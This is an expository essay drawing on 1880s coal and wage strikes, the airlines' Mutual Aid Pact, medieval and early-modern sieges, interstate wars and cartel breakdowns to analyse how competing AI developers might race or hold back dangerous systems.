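On June 23, 1884, nearly 1,800 coal miners in Ohio's Hocking Valley went on strike against a wage cut. The mine operators expected resistance but thought the miners would soon give in, so they waited for the first two weeks. The strike lasted almost nine months, until the miners accepted the operators' terms on March 18, 1885, and went back to work.

The strike was expensive for both sides. According to Remarkable Ohio's *The Hocking Valley Coal Strike 1884-1885*, the text of a historical marker, the operators had cut the rate for a ton of coal from 70 cents to 60. By striking, a miner gave up 60 cents a ton for the chance to earn an extra 10 cents a ton later, so he would need six months at the higher rate to make up for each month on strike. If the miners had won in March, they would have needed more than four years to recover their lost pay.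 The operators brought in hundreds of strikebreakers and hired detectives to guard the mines. But Geraghty and Wiseman report that the strikebreakers produced less than half as much as the regular miners and that the operators made no profit.

Geraghty and Wiseman see the strike as a war of attrition in which neither side knew how long the other could last. When each side's costs are hidden from the other, the theory predicts that the side with lower costs will usually win, and that strikes will last longer when more money is at stake or the sides look evenly matched.

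### Who won the wage strikes of the 1880s

Geraghty and Wiseman tested these predictions with an 1888 report in which the US Commissioner of Labor tried to list every strike in the country from 1881 to 1886. Their data cover 4,410 strikes in thirteen states, of which 2,113 were over wages. The commissioner's agents recorded what workers earned before and after each strike but not what either side had demanded, so the amount in dispute is clear only where wages changed. That left 1,108 strikes. Workers won a raise in 746 of them and failed to stop a cut in the other 362. Since successful strikes were more likely to enter the sample, Geraghty and Wiseman gave extra weight to the failures.

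In simplified form, the time T for which a side will hold out is

T = a × own cost + b × other side's cost + c × prize + e.

The last term, e, stands for the side's private information. If the theory is right, a is negative, and b and c are positive. We expect b to be positive because a side holds out longer if it expects its opponent to give way. Workers and employers each have their own version of the equation. The workers win if their T is larger, and the strike lasts as long as the smaller T.

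Nobody can observe how much longer the winning side of a strike would have held out. Geraghty and Wiseman therefore estimated the workers' chance of winning and the length of the strike. They inferred from who won that a side holds out longer when the strike costs it less. They had no direct measure of either side's costs, so they used local conditions that would raise or lower those costs.

| Difference between two strikes | Whose cost changes | Workers' chance of winning, in percentage points |
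|---|---|---|
| One began between April and September | Lower for workers | +17 |
| Local unskilled workers were jobless for one more month a year | Higher for workers | −37 |
| The local unskilled wage was 10 cents a day higher | Lower for workers | +4 |
| All the employees struck instead of half | Higher for the employer | +9 |
| The firm's annual output was worth $100,000 more | Higher for the employer | +4 |
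| The firm had $1,000 more capital per worker | Lower for the employer | −13 |

Warm weather made it easier for strikers to live without pay, and they could fall back on unskilled work if it paid well locally. An employer lost less during a strike if machines did more of the work. All these effects are in the direction the theory predicts.

The size of these effects is much less certain. When Geraghty and Wiseman used a method that does not assume the effects are linear, a warm-weather start added 8 points instead of 17, and an extra month of unemployment subtracted 5 instead of 37. They also had to use city or state averages in place of figures for the firm itself. The result for capital could also count against the theory, since a firm with expensive machinery may lose more when the machinery stands idle.

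Strikes lasted longer when the prize was larger. Adding $100 a day to the wage bill in dispute lengthened a strike by about five days. Strikes in which the workers' predicted chance of winning was between 40 and 60 percent lasted about eleven days longer than more lopsided ones, a large difference given that the median strike lasted eleven days. A side that expects to be outlasted has reason to give up early, but if the odds are close, both sides can reasonably hope that the other will give up first. By the same reasoning, two AI developers that looked equally able to hold out would have the longest races and the longest periods of mutual restraint.

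Each side also tried to appear unharmed by the strike. In 1883, coal owners in Pittsburgh claimed not to care how long a strike lasted, while the miners said all was going well and dismissed the owners' statements as "the veriest buncombe". An Ohio mine operator said he would not have dared tell his men about a large order, for fear they would see a good chance to strike.

In *Bargaining Power, Strike Duration, and Wage Outcomes*, Card and Olson (1992) studied some 2,000 disputes from the same years. Most ended either in a clear union victory or in a return to work on the old terms. The longer a strike lasted, the less likely the workers were to win it. Workers did better in disputes that involved fewer people and in strikes that a union had ordered. They did much worse after May 1886, when a bomb at a labor rally in Chicago's Haymarket Square turned opinion against unions. Whatever helped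 workers withstand a strike also tended to increase the raise they got if they won. The ability to hold out therefore seems to have affected both who won and how much they won, whereas the simplest models treat the prize as fixed.

### Strikes that fit other models better

The main rival theory, which economists call a screening model, assumes that only the workers lack information. They do not know how profitable their employer is, so they begin by demanding a high wage and lower the demand as the strike goes on, because an employer that could easily afford the wage would already have agreed to it. The model predicts that the agreed wage will fall gradually as strikes get longer.

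In Card and Olson's data, workers gained less on average from longer strikes, as this prediction implies, but the average fell because fewer strikers won anything, not because they settled for smaller and smaller raises. Geraghty and Wiseman estimate that an employer who endured one more day of a strike lowered the final daily wage by less than 0.14 cents. If a strike stopped all production, the average firm would have needed more than sixteen months to recover the cost of that extra day. Holding out for another day would hardly have been worthwhile for an employer trying to prove that it was poor, but it might have been for one that hoped the strikers would give up the next day.

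Screening has a mixed record in later wage bargaining too. Card (1988), in *Strikes and Wages*, tested a screening model on a large sample of union contracts and found no systematic relation between strikes and the wages that followed. Tracy, in *An Empirical Test of an Asymmetric Information Model of Strikes*, found some support for such a model in major American contract negotiations. Neither result is direct evidence for or against the war of attrition, since screening could fail for reasons unrelated to both sides' endurance.

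Modern labor disputes often involve no strike. Cramton and Tracy (1992), in *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining*, point out that American workers frequently stay at work under an expired contract while negotiations continue. Delay then costs both sides far less than it would during a strike. An AI developer that uses a system for its own research without releasing it is in a similar position, because it gives up sales but still benefits from the system.

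The best model of a strike can depend on what the strike is about. Huberman and Young (1995), in *What Did Unions Do... An Analysis of Canadian Strike Data, 1901-14*, compared a screening model, a war of attrition and a model in which strikes come in waves. The screening model performed poorly for strikes over matters other than wages. For strikes over several issues, the best explanation combined waves with elements of attrition.

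*Strikes in British Coal Mining, 1893–1940* (Campolieti, 2021) tested several models against strike statistics and observers' accounts. The evidence was often at odds with the war of attrition and better fitted the idea that strikes are a safety valve, releasing grievances that have built up over time. So a long and costly contest need not be a calculation about who can last longer, even in coal mining, the industry of the Hocking Valley strike.

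The war of attrition model seems to fit strikes best where one side had to win outright and neither could judge how long the other would last. Both conditions were common in America in the 1880s. The model fits less well where the parties could bargain during the strike, or where anger mattered more than the expected gain.

### What happens when outsiders pay

Cases in which someone else pays the holding costs are a better test of them. In October 1958, a machinists' union demanding another 42 cents an hour shut down Capital Airlines. Time's *Aviation United Front* reported that Capital and five rivals, including American and United, had agreed to help any member grounded by a strike. The other airlines would run extra flights for the grounded airline's passengers and give it what those flights earned after expenses. This was expected to cover Capital's loss of $50,000 a day.

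The agreement, known as the Mutual Aid Pact, became more generous over the next twenty years. A 1962 amendment guaranteed a struck airline a quarter of its normal operating expenses for the flights it could not run (Cimini 1971, *Airline Experience under the Railway Labor Act*). In 1969, the members raised this to half at the start of a strike, falling to 35 percent after four weeks.

A struck airline saves most of its fuel and wages, so half of its normal expenses could be more than it still had to pay. *Labor Policy and the Airlines' Mutual Aid Pact*, a law review note from 1975, lists what happened to three airlines after the 1969 change:

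| Airline | Length of strike | Share of operations that continued | Profit during the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | 4 months | None | $810,000 |
| Northwest | 5 months | 29% | $17.9 million before tax |
| Mohawk | 3 months | None | $29,000 |

The money came from competitors. United, the largest contributor, estimated that without the Pact it would have had about $30 million more in working capital at the end of 1970. Northwest benefited most from the payments. According to Time, strikes had grounded it for about one day in ten since 1960.

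An airline that profits during a strike has no holding cost, so it resembles the rival that never yields. If the union knows this, theory suggests it should give in at once or not strike at all. Subsidising one side could therefore shorten strikes. Hutchens, Lipsky and Stern (1992) argue in *Unemployment Insurance and Strikes* that payments to strikers could have the same effect, since an employer may settle sooner with workers who can afford to stay out.

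In practice, the Pact seems to have made strikes longer. Unterberger and Koziara (1980), in *The Demise of Airline Strike Insurance*, examined payments and strikes from the Pact's start in 1958 until the Airline Deregulation Act ended it in 1978. They concluded that it had brought higher costs and benefits "and longer strikes, but little else".

The government body that regulated the airlines disagreed, and in 1974 a federal court upheld its finding that the Pact would probably have no serious effect on airlines' willingness to prolong strikes. Cimini also thought the effect hard to establish. Several large airlines stayed out of the Pact for most of the 1960s, and the payments did not cover a struck member's full losses. But Cimini was writing about the years before the more generous payments took effect. None of the covered strikes that Cimini listed from 1958 to 1969 lasted more than 82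 days, while the three in the table lasted between three and five months. This comparison is only suggestive, because it involves few strikes and one TWA strike under the new terms lasted just two days.

The unions also had outside money, which may be one reason they did not give in. The Teamsters, a union of transport workers, lent $100,000 to flight engineers on strike against United in the 1950s, and later provided $200,000 for a strike against Eastern. Both sides can hold out for longer when each has backers.

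There is firmer evidence that subsidies make strikes more frequent. Hutchens and colleagues studied American unemployment benefits from 1960 to 1974. Many states paid strikers if their employer managed to keep operating at close to normal levels, and most paid other employees whom a strike had put out of work. Employers repaid part of the money through higher taxes. If B is the weekly benefit, m the share that the employer repays and t the worker's tax rate, the subsidy from everyone else is

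B × (1 − m + t/(1 − t)).

The last part is included because the benefits were free of income tax. For a weekly benefit of $100, with the employer repaying 62 percent and the worker taxed at 20 percent, the subsidy is $63 a week.

In states with either kind of rule, a 1 percent higher benefit ceiling went with about 0.5 percent more strikes. The result held when Hutchens and colleagues compared each state with itself over time, which rules out explanations based on lasting differences between states. In the 27 states where they could calculate the subsidy, it was more closely related to the number of strikes than the benefit ceiling was. They could not separate the effect of paying strikers from the effect of paying their colleagues, and they did not test whether the strikes lasted longer. Their data on length covered only disputes that had already become strikes, which may differ from disputes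 that were settled without a strike.

Outside money for all AI developers would tend to prolong either contest, but money for only one might end it early by convincing the others that they could not outlast that developer.

### Why neither side would compromise

Fewer than 9 percent of American strikes between 1881 and 1885 ended in compromise, compared with 36 percent from 1938 to 1941. Compromise was difficult partly because offering it looked like admitting weakness. During an 1886 strike at a brass foundry in New Haven, a representative of the Knights of Labor, a national labor organisation, approached the manufacturers' association to discuss terms. The association's president replied that the men must return to work unconditionally. The strikers surrendered later that day.

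Card and Olson suggest that many strikes were really about whether workers could bargain collectively at all, which is hard to compromise on. If so, compromise should have become more common once workers had won that right. Geraghty and Wiseman found instead that compromise was 11 percentage points less likely where an earlier strike in the same industry and place had succeeded, and 13 points less likely where unions were legal. They blame distrust, the lack of an impartial arbitrator, and profits too small to leave much room for a deal.

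The distrust was well founded. In 1885, the Knights of Labor won a strike against the financier Jay Gould's Wabash Railroad, which reversed a pay cut and recognised the union. Gould soon began firing union officials, and a second strike the next year failed. Courts in most states would not enforce labor contracts. Amodei's doubts about enforcing a joint pause suggest that AI developers have a similar problem.

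An arbitrator can propose a compromise without making either side look weak. But workers in the 1880s had little reason to see the government as neutral, and in the 1890s state militias and federal troops helped defeat two famous strikes. Attitudes had begun to change by 1897, when official arbitrators from several states invited the operators to talk during a coal strike. The miners settled for a smaller raise than they had wanted, and the operators agreed not to bring new workers into the areas on strike.

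No impartial arbitrator has authority over all the leading AI developers. Geraghty and Wiseman observe that when a company has its headquarters in one country and its workers in another, neither government is neutral. The same is true when developers are in rival countries, since each government may want its own companies to be ahead. A government could more easily arbitrate between domestic companies, if it did not favour one of them.

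Arbitration would also affect the two contests differently. If developers are racing, an arbitrator could propose a date for all of them to stop, so that none has to concede first. If they are holding back, an arbitrator could settle who may deploy and when, which would end the restraint sooner. That would be safe only if the arbitrator also decided whether the systems were ready.

It is less clear that AI developers have too little to divide. In the early 1880s, wholesalers played manufacturers off against each other and kept manufacturers' profits low, so they had little to offer their workers. As manufacturers gained market power, their margins grew and compromise became more common. Compromise was rare in printing, where competition was fierce, and in building, the most concentrated industry in the data. Geraghty and Wiseman suggest that employers in highly concentrated industries could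 cooperate to withstand strikes, so they had no need to compromise.

Rising prices also seem to have encouraged compromise, because employers could grant raises more easily. The share of strikes that ended in compromise rose from 11 percent between 1880 and 1896, when prices were falling slightly, to 38 percent between 1916 and 1921, when inflation averaged more than 10 percent a year. But it was still 27 percent between 1922 and 1933, although prices were falling faster than in the 1880s. The habit of negotiating, or the institutions that supported it, may have outlasted the conditions that first made it easier.

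AI developers might expect enormous profits and still be unable to share them. If one company is likely to take most of the market, a larger market gives each company more reason to hold out. A deal is easier to reach if several can do well, such as one that lets a slower developer catch up. Large future profits are also of little use to a company that needs money now.

The prize in a wage strike is unusually easy to measure. For a worker it is the difference between two wages, and for the employer it is that difference multiplied by the number of workers. Even so, when Geraghty and Wiseman used both measures to explain how long strikes lasted, only the second had a statistically clear effect. By contrast, an AI developer's prize may depend on a system that does not exist yet, and rivals may disagree even about whether it is better to go first or second. The strike data can therefore suggest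 which way a change in costs would push developers, but not how many months of racing or restraint it would add.

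## What do sieges show about supplies and terms of surrender?

In a siege, each side has to guess how long the other can last. The garrison knows how much food and powder it has left. The besieging commander knows how many soldiers are sick, when their pay will run out and how long they can stay in the trenches once the weather turns. Either side can concede, the garrison by surrendering and the besieger by marching away. As in a strike, each side gains by appearing well supplied.

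Sieges resemble a contest between AI developers less closely than strikes do. In a siege, one side already holds the prize, the other is trying to take it by force, and an outside army may arrive and end the contest. Historians also tend to write about the most dramatic sieges, so individual cases can show how a deadline or an offer of terms may work, but not how often it works that way.

Commanders tried to change both how long the food would last and what the enemy believed about it. *Sieges in the Long Eighteenth Century* (Daly, 2022) describes how some governors expelled civilians as "useless mouths", a medieval practice that survived into the eighteenth century. At Tournai in 1745, the French commander Maurice de Saxe forced refugees back into the fortress because he knew they would use up its supplies. Besiegers suffered too, with some 12,000 killed or wounded in taking Lille in 1708.

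An AI developer's rivals are in much the same position as besiegers. They may know what the developer spends each month, but not how long its investors are willing to keep funding it.

### Surrender on a fixed date

A garrison and a besieger could avoid an open-ended wait by agreeing that the garrison would surrender if no friendly army relieved it by a set date. The besieger usually stopped attacking in the meantime. Two such agreements led to major battles between England and Scotland.

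In 1313, Robert Bruce, king of Scots, demanded the surrender of the English garrison at Stirling Castle. His brother Edward besieged it, and the two sides agreed that the garrison would hand over the castle if no English army relieved it by midsummer 1314. Edward II of England could not ignore this challenge, so he raised the largest army that had ever invaded Scotland, one and a half to three times the size of Bruce's. To arrive in time, he marched it seventy miles in a week, which exhausted the men and horses. Bruce knew where the English were going and roughly when they had to get there, so he camped beside woodland that would hamper their cavalry. He defeated them at Bannockburn on June 23 and 24, and the attempt to relieve the castle failed.

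Nineteen years later, the English were the besiegers. They cut off the Scottish port of Berwick in late March 1333, and Edward III arrived with the main army on May 9. Berwick's walls and plentiful provisions seemed good enough for a long siege. But by the end of June, bombardment and fire had ruined much of the town and the garrison was close to exhaustion. The governor, Alexander Seton, asked for a truce. Edward agreed on condition that the town surrender if it was not relieved by July 11, and took Seton's son and eleven others as hostages.

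On the last day of the truce, a Scottish army under Archibald Douglas crossed into England, and about 200 of its horsemen fought their way into the town. The defenders argued that this counted as relief. Edward replied that relief had to come directly from Scotland, and these men had come from the English side. He hanged Seton's son in front of the walls and ordered two more hostages killed each day until the town surrendered.

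A second agreement, on July 15, was harder to dispute. Berwick would surrender unless one of three things happened by sunset on July 19: 200 Scottish men-at-arms fought their way into the town, the Scottish army forced its way across a particular stretch of the River Tweed, or it defeated the English in open battle on Scottish soil. If the town surrendered, the inhabitants could leave with their belongings and the garrison could go free. Edward let the new Scottish commander in Berwick ride out to tell Douglas the terms.

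Douglas had been trying to draw the English away by burning the countryside and besieging Bamburgh Castle, where Edward's queen was staying. A similar diversion had saved Berwick in 1319, but this time Edward stayed where he was, and Douglas had no time to build siege equipment. Edward placed his army on Halidon Hill, which overlooked both the town and the river crossing. On July 19, Douglas sent his men across a marsh and up the slope under arrow fire. They outnumbered the English by about two to one but lost thousands, including Douglas himself. Berwick surrendered the next day.

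In the ferry contest, a company known to run out of money on a certain date leaves on the first day. These deadlines had a different effect because they involved a third party who could send help. Before the deadlines were set, Edward II and Douglas could wait for a better moment to do so. Afterwards, waiting meant losing the besieged place, so they had to fight by a certain day near a certain spot, and the besieger could prepare for them. Both relieving armies were larger than the besieger's, and both lost. Two battles can't prove that the deadlines caused the defeats, but the rushed march to Stirling and the attack on Halidon Hill are hard to explain without them.

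An AI developer could create the same pressure by announcing that it would release a risky system on a certain date unless the government acted. The government would have to intervene by then, whether or not it was ready. The quarrel over the horsemen at Berwick also shows that an unclear condition can restart a conflict. Developers that agreed to hold back "until the system is safe" could easily disagree about whether it was safe.

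### How surrender terms changed with time

According to Daly, European besiegers normally offered terms before starting a siege and repeated the offer as it went on, but the terms were likely to get worse the longer the garrison waited. The best terms let the garrison march out with its weapons and possessions, free to fight elsewhere, while the worst required its members to hand over their arms and become prisoners of war. Custom allowed the attackers to kill the garrison and sack the town if they took it by storm after the garrison had refused to surrender once there was a practicable breach, a hole in the walls wide enough for an assault.

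The ferry companies can show how worsening terms affect a contest. Suppose a buyer offers $6 million for the boats of whichever company withdraws, and reduces the offer by $500,000 every month. Winning is worth 12 million more than withdrawing without a sale, so the prize is now 12 million minus the current offer. A month's delay costs a company 1 million in losses and another half a million off the price of its boats. In the mixed equilibrium, each company's concession rate is therefore

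λ = (1 + 0.5) / (12 − current offer).

| Offer to the company that withdraws | Concession rate at the start | Contests still going after six months | Concession rate after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/12 a month | 37% | 1/12 a month |
| $6 million at any time | 1/6 a month | 14% | 1/6 a month |
| $6 million, falling by $500,000 a month | 1/4 a month | 9% | 1/12 a month |

The shrinking offer ends more contests in the first six months than the permanent one, although it is less generous. But after a year it has shrunk to nothing, and a company that is still sailing has no more reason to withdraw than if the buyer had never made an offer.

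The terms available to a besieged garrison worsened most sharply when the attackers stormed the breach. A garrison with no hope of relief therefore had good reason to surrender before the assault, but less reason to do so weeks earlier. A governor who surrendered too soon also risked disgrace with his king and, on rare occasions, execution. Both armies could see when there was a practicable breach, meaning one that troops could storm, and custom treated a defence that had lasted that long as honourable. The breach therefore helped settle when the garrison should yield, much as the rule that the later arrival gives way can settle a dispute between animals.

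The Duke of Marlborough, who led the English and Dutch forces in the War of the Spanish Succession (1701–14), conducted 26 sieges in the Low Countries, all of which ended in a negotiated surrender. This fits the idea that the threat of a sack worked so well that nobody had to carry it out, but Daly gives other reasons, including more powerful artillery and a changing idea of honour. In 1710, Louis XIV reportedly scolded an officer for "playing the hero at the wrong time". By 1770, military writers were describing the sack of towns as a thing of the past.

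Harsh examples did not always produce early surrenders. In 1707, the Duke of Berwick, who commanded the army of the French-backed king of Spain, had the town of Xativa razed to discourage other places from resisting as stubbornly. Seven years later, the people of Barcelona resisted Berwick even after his troops had broken in. When the city asked for terms, he said that he could kill everyone, but he spared their lives and property.

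Good terms are also useless if the garrison does not trust them. Haarlem surrendered to the Spanish in 1573, and the Duke of Alba had the garrison killed despite earlier assurances. A garrison that expects to be killed after surrendering may as well fight on.

If AI developers are racing, a reward that shrinks every month until they stop would encourage them to stop early. But if they are holding back from deployment, terms that worsen the longer they wait would lead them to deploy sooner.

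Developers would hold back longer if their terms improved with delay. In the earlier example, two developers each lose $10 million a month and hold back for three months on average. If a government cut each developer's future taxes by $5 million for every month it waited, waiting would cost half as much and they would hold back for six months on average. If the tax cut grew by more than $10 million a month, neither would want to deploy until it stopped growing.

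### Vauban's timetable

Sébastien Le Prestre de Vauban, Louis XIV's leading military engineer, drew up a model schedule for capturing a fortress. HistoryNet puts it at 48 days and Daly at 41. The attackers dug trenches parallel to the walls, each closer than the last, until their guns were near enough to open a breach. Vauban meant the total only as a general guide to the provisions needed, but some of his contemporaries treated it as a law. Frederick the Great of Prussia wrote that conducting sieges "has become a trade like that of carpenter or clock-maker".

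A shared forecast like this could shorten resistance because the defenders could no longer hope to outlast the enemy. If both sides expect the walls to fail in the seventh week and no relief is coming, the garrison cannot win by holding out through the sixth, so it may accept good terms while they are still available.

Actual sieges varied too much for anyone to predict their length to the day. Clare (2010), in *Attack and Defense at the 1704 Siege of Landau*, gives the lengths of several long ones from the War of the Spanish Succession:

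| Siege | Length in days |
|---|---|
| Landau, 1703 | 35 |
| Landau, 1704 | 77 |
| Landau, 1702 | 84 |
| Turin, 1706 | 96 |
| Lille, 1708 | 117 |
| Alicante, 1708 | 139 |
| Verrua, 1704 | 152 |
| Gibraltar, 1704 | 249 |

Yet all four sieges of Landau during the war, including the 35-day one, lasted longer than most others. The typical siege must therefore have ended in less than five weeks, sooner than the timetable allowed. Many of the besieged places were probably weaker than the strong fortress Vauban had in mind.

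Attackers did not always follow the schedule either. In *Vauban under siege*, Ostwald (2007) compared Vauban's theory with practice and found that impatient commanders often overruled their engineers and chose faster methods that killed more people. Forecasts could also become outdated. In the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, the old fortresses of Péronne, Belfort and Verdun held out against modern rifled artillery for longer than seemed likely.

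The siege of Landau in 1704 shows why a garrison might resist even if it expected to lose. After the French defeat at Blenheim that August, a garrison of about 7,000 faced an allied force more than ten times as large. The French had stocked the fortress well, while the attackers did not have all their heavy guns at the start and had to dig in ground flooded by autumn rain. The garrison surrendered on November 25. Clare explains that by then it had protected the retreating French army and kept the allies from making full use of their victory at Blenheim.

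Delay was therefore worth something to the French king even though the fortress fell, whereas a ferry company that is sure to lose gains nothing by delaying. Holding back a dangerous AI system is more like defending Landau. Each month of restraint can benefit the public, for example by giving others time to prepare, even if one developer is certain to deploy in the end. But the developer has little reason to wait unless it shares in the benefit, just as a governor might have surrendered earlier if he had no king to answer to.

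### Attrition in wars between states

Statistical studies of whole wars avoid the problem of picking memorable cases, but they measure endurance only roughly. Briffa (2014), in *What Determines the Duration of War?*, applied a test from research on animal fights to 44 wars between pairs of states from 1823 to 2003. If the weaker side quits once it realises it is weaker, wars should be shorter when the winner is stronger. If each side fights until it can bear no more, wars should last longer when the loser is stronger, and the winner's strength should not shorten them.

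Wars lasted longer when either side had larger armed forces or scored higher on an index of power that combines population, industry and military strength. Briffa concludes that some form of attrition explains the length of wars better than a comparison of strength does. However, the winner's power predicted length better than the loser's, whereas a war of attrition should depend mainly on how long the loser can last. Briffa suggests that winners may fight longer than they need to, perhaps to discourage another war. Large states may also fight over larger areas and for larger stakes, which would lengthen wars whatever made the loser quit.

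Wars also tended to be shorter when one side was much more powerful, but this result was not statistically significant. It is consistent with the American strikes of the 1880s, in which evenly matched sides held out longer.

Langlois and Langlois (2009), in *Does Attrition Behavior Help Explain the Duration of Interstate Wars?*, studied states' willingness to suffer instead of their power. They measured this willingness by the share of a state's population serving in its armed forces. According to Briffa's summary, this share influenced the other state's decision to give up. States therefore seem to respond to the burdens an enemy has visibly accepted, as the theory of hidden endurance predicts.

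*How Initiators End Their Wars* (Slantchev 2004) studied 104 wars between 1816 and 1991 and found that they lasted longer when the outcome was harder to foresee. The states that started the wars tended to do worse the longer the fighting went on. What the two sides learned during a war mattered more than what they had known beforehand, and stronger initiators were slower to revise their expectations. A leading AI developer might likewise take longer than its rivals to recognise that it had misjudged how long they could hold out.

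## What do price wars show about how restraint fails?

In a cartel, competing firms agree to keep their prices high. Each could win customers by cutting its price first, but if the others respond with their own cuts, the price war leaves all of them earning less. AI developers that hold back a system are in a similar position if releasing it first would be profitable. A cartel's restraint harms customers and is usually illegal, whereas restraint over a dangerous AI system may protect the public. But both kinds of restraint fail if one rival stops holding back, and economists have detailed records of how cartels failed in this way.

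The first firm to break a cartel agreement gains, at least until the others respond, so a cartel is not itself a war of attrition. A war of attrition can begin later, if the firms lose money in a crowded market and each waits for another to leave.

### Price wars that start when nobody cheats

When a firm's sales fall, it often cannot tell whether a rival has secretly undercut it or customers are buying less. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows how a cartel can survive this uncertainty. In the model, firms agree to limit how much they sell. Each firm sees the market price but not its rivals' sales, and the price depends on total sales and random changes in demand. The firms therefore choose a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all compete freely for a fixed period and then limit their sales again.

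In equilibrium, no firm ever sells more than its share, so when the price drops below the trigger, every firm can work out that weak demand caused the drop. They start a price war anyway, because if they ignored the low price, a firm could oversell in future without consequences, and the agreement would collapse.

Let r be a firm's weekly profit while all hold back, w its weekly profit in a price war, L the length of a war in weeks and F the chance each week that one begins. If the firm values future profits as much as present ones, its average weekly profit is

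w + (r − w)/(1 + F × L).

Suppose r is 10, w is 6, and random dips in demand have a 2.5 percent chance of starting a war each week. A firm that secretly oversells earns 11 a week instead of 10, but it pushes the price down and makes a war more likely.

| What the firm does | Weekly chance of a price war | Average profit if wars last 10 weeks | Average profit if wars last 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
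| Holds back | 2.5% | 9.20 | 8.67 |
| Oversells, with a small effect on the price | 5% | 9.33 | 8.50 |
| Oversells, with a large effect on the price | 10% | 8.50 | 7.67 |

If overselling is hard to notice, ten-week price wars are too short to deter it. Twenty-week wars do deter it, but they cost honest firms more, since weak demand still sets them off. Green and Porter note that firms may therefore do best to give up some profit in normal times so that wars can be rarer and shorter. AI developers might likewise keep to a modest limit more reliably than to a strict one, which each would be more tempted to break.

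In Fudenberg and Koh's models, news about a rival may arrive late but is never wrong. Firms that watch prices get prompt but unreliable news, which changes how long a punishment should last. If they responded to the first low price by competing forever, a 2.5 percent weekly chance of a false alarm would end their restraint after forty weeks on average. Two AI developers that had agreed to pace themselves could face the same problem. If one developer's systems suddenly improved, the other might not know whether its rival had broken the agreement or found a more efficient method.

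The firms in the model also punish everyone because they cannot target only a suspected cheater. They all sell the same product at the same price, so a price cut aimed at one firm would hurt them all. AI developers might be able to inspect a suspected cheater or cut it off from shared benefits. But if their only response is to race again, they too would punish the developers that kept the agreement.

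### The railroad cartel of the 1880s

The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of American railroads that set freight rates. In *A Study of Cartel Stability*, Porter (1983) used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether the cartel switched between cooperation and price wars. Porter modelled demand and the railroads' pricing together, allowing the railroads to differ, and found that changes in demand and costs could not explain the movements in prices and quantities without such switches.

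In an example Green and Porter give, with figures close to Porter's estimates, a price war begins about once a year and lasts ten weeks, so the firms spend about a fifth of their time in price wars. In the model, these wars help hold the cartel together, although an observer who saw only the wars might conclude that it kept breaking down.

Later research supports this account only in part. *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (Ellison, 1994) tested several explanations, looked for signs of secret price cuts and found some support for Green and Porter's theory. *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* found that unexpected changes in demand helped explain when the cartel lowered its rates, but so did the entry of new firms.

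While the Great Lakes were closed to shipping, the number of weeks until they opened also helped to explain rate cuts. Even a well-run cartel might have lowered its official rate before the ships returned, so a cut did not necessarily mean the cartel had broken down. AI developers might likewise relax their restraint in advance if they knew when a new competitor would arrive.

### Who breaks ranks first

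A firm that needs money soon has less reason to protect its future profits. Suppose a firm earns 10 a year by keeping to a cartel's prices. If it undercuts the others, it earns 18 in the first year and 6 a year after that. Let δ be the value it places today on a dollar it would receive next year. It keeps to the agreement only if

δ ≥ (18 − 10)/(18 − 6), or about 0.67.

A healthy firm that discounts the future at 10 percent a year values next year's dollar at 91 cents, so it keeps its prices high. If the same firm had a 40 percent chance of going bankrupt within the year, it would value that dollar at only 55 cents and would do better to undercut its rivals.

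*Firm Financial Condition and Airline Price Wars* (Busse, 2002) tested this idea on 14 major airlines between 1985 and 1992. Airlines in worse financial condition were more likely to start price wars, especially if they had large debts relative to their size. The railroads may have had the same weakness. *The JEC Revisited* compares their cartel with one formed by express companies in the same period. The railroads had large debts and their agreement broke down often, while the express companies were all creditors and their cartel did not break down. Two cartels are too few to show that debt caused the difference, but the comparison fits the airline evidence.

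Financially weak firms do not always stop cooperating on prices. *Financial condition and product market cooperation* (2015) points out that all the evidence of them doing so came from airlines in periods of high idle capacity. In a later period with little idle capacity, financially weak airlines were more likely to cooperate in raising fares. This is probably because an airline with empty seats can raise cash by cutting fares, whereas one with full planes has few extra seats to sell and gains more from higher fares.

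The same may be true of AI developers. A developer with spare computers could earn money quickly by releasing a system it had been holding back. One whose computers were already busy serving customers would gain less, even if it was just as short of cash.

*How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* found that airlines' quality, measured by mishandled baggage and late flights, fell when they were in financial distress. An AI developer under financial pressure might similarly keep to an agreed release date but spend less on testing, which rivals would find harder to notice than a change to the release date.

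### How long cartels last and what ends them

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven years and a maximum of 29. These figures probably overstate how long cartels usually last, since authorities may never notice one that collapses within months.

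| What ended the cartel | Number of cartels | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation of another cartel | 13 | 8.8 |
| Customer complaint | 7 | 4.0 |
| Other investigation, including those begun by whistleblowers | 29 | 8.2 |
| A member confessed in return for leniency | 17 | 10.3 |
| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 |
| Growth of competitors outside the cartel | 7 | 6.4 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 |

Cheating was more common than the table suggests. In many cartels, some members cheated for years while the others tolerated it or punished it lightly. It can also be hard to tell when a cartel ended. Members of an organic peroxides cartel later disagreed about whether their agreement had ended around 1992 or had only worked badly for a while.

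Firms confessed to cartels partly for business reasons. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc, already under investigation for fixing vitamin prices, told the European authorities about another cartel, in the feed additive methionine. It did not mention a third, in methylglucamine, and the authorities later fined it for that one. The methionine cartel no longer had much effect on prices because Monsanto, a large and growing producer, refused to join, whereas the methylglucamine cartel's two members controlled the whole world market. Levenstein and Suslow therefore class cartels that ended through confession, cheating or outside competition as "natural deaths", in which restraint had stopped being worthwhile for at least one firm.

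Outside competition could end a cartel quickly. Chinese producers' share of the world market for vitamin B6 rose from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993, and by mid-1994 the cartel's members had decided to give up. More than a third of the cartels tried to keep competitors out or drive them from the market, for example by buying them or refusing to license technology. AI developers would face a similar threat from a company that never joined their agreement and could build a similar system. Each month of restraint would give that company time to catch up, and members would lose customers to it even if they all kept their word.

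The strongest protection against a cartel breaking up on its own was a plan for compensating members that sold less than their share. Cartels with such a plan were 86 percent less likely to break up this way in any given year. In the vitamin A cartel, a firm that sold too much had to slow its sales so that the others could catch up. If it was still well ahead at the end of the year, it had to buy vitamins from them. This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, in which the leading developer waits for its rival, but the cartel also required a payment if waiting did not close the gap.

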